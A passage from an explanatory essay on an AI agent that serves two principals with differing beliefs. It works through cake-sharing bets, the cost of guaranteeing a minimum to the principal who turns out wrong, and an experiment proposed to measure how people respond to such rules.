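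Bob could similarly adopt Alice's forecasts. The two would then always give the same probability to what the robot sees, so his weight would never change. But he would have to give up bets that he considers favourable, and the robot would also use Alice's beliefs to decide what was good for him. This protection is useful to a principal who knows that his forecasts are poor, but the principals most at risk don't know this about their own.

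Unfairness matters even to someone who cares only about cooperation, because a principal who gets nothing from the agent has little reason to keep supporting it. Bob may be easier to keep if he never doubts his 50%, because he then expects his luck to improve, like Principal 2 on the ice. If he realizes from the record that Alice is right, he will expect almost nothing from then on and will leave if he can.

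### The price of a guaranteed minimum

The principals could limit their losses by guaranteeing something to whoever turns out to be wrong. For the cake, suppose the robot makes the colour bet but sometimes splits the cake instead, using a random draw. If it splits with probability m/20, the loser expects m and the winner expects 30 − m/2. Before they see the colour, Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of winning, so each expects

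0.9 × (30 − m/2) + 0.1 × m = 27 − 0.35m

| Loser expects | Winner expects | Each expects before seeing the colour | Total after seeing the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 25.25 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 23.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each of them therefore expects to lose 0.35 units per unit of guarantee. If each were only 70% sure, the expected loss would be 0.05, and below two thirds they would prefer the even split anyway. The last column rises, so an ex post agent with equal weights would regard the guarantee as a gain.

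A random draw is a rather weak guarantee, since when m is 10 the loser still gets nothing half the time. If the robot could cut the cake into quarters, and Alice and Bob each valued one quarter at 10 and three quarters at 25, it could always give the loser a quarter without leaving the winner worse off on average.

Guaranteeing a minimum weight works less well. If Bob is guaranteed 30% of the weight, the robot still gives Alice all of a red cake. If he is guaranteed 35%, the robot splits every cake, and both principals lose the whole benefit of the bet. For decisions with only a few options, a guarantee should therefore specify what each principal receives.

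How large the guarantee, m, can be depends on the alternatives. Suppose Alice and Bob could each rent their own robot, an option each values at 24 before seeing the colour. They will share a robot only if m is below about 8.6. If the loser can walk away after seeing the colour and get something worth 5, the agreement holds only if m is at least 5, so any value from 5 to about 8.6 will work. If walking away were worth 10, no guarantee would both attract them at the start and keep the loser from leaving. They would need a way to discourage leaving, such as a deposit.

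Critch listed the principals' alternatives and fairness among the problems that a complete negotiation framework would have to solve, and he told Filan that he did not know the right balance. How much a mistaken principal deserves is an ethical question that no experiment can settle, but researchers could measure how people respond to the rule. They could have pairs of people share a program that divides money over many rounds, vary the guarantees between pairs, and let either person leave at a known cost. They would then record how many pairs accept each version at the start and how far behind people are when they leave. If most people who fall behind stay until they are getting almost nothing, a small guarantee would be enough to keep the agreement going, but if they leave as soon as they fall behind, only a nearly even split would last.
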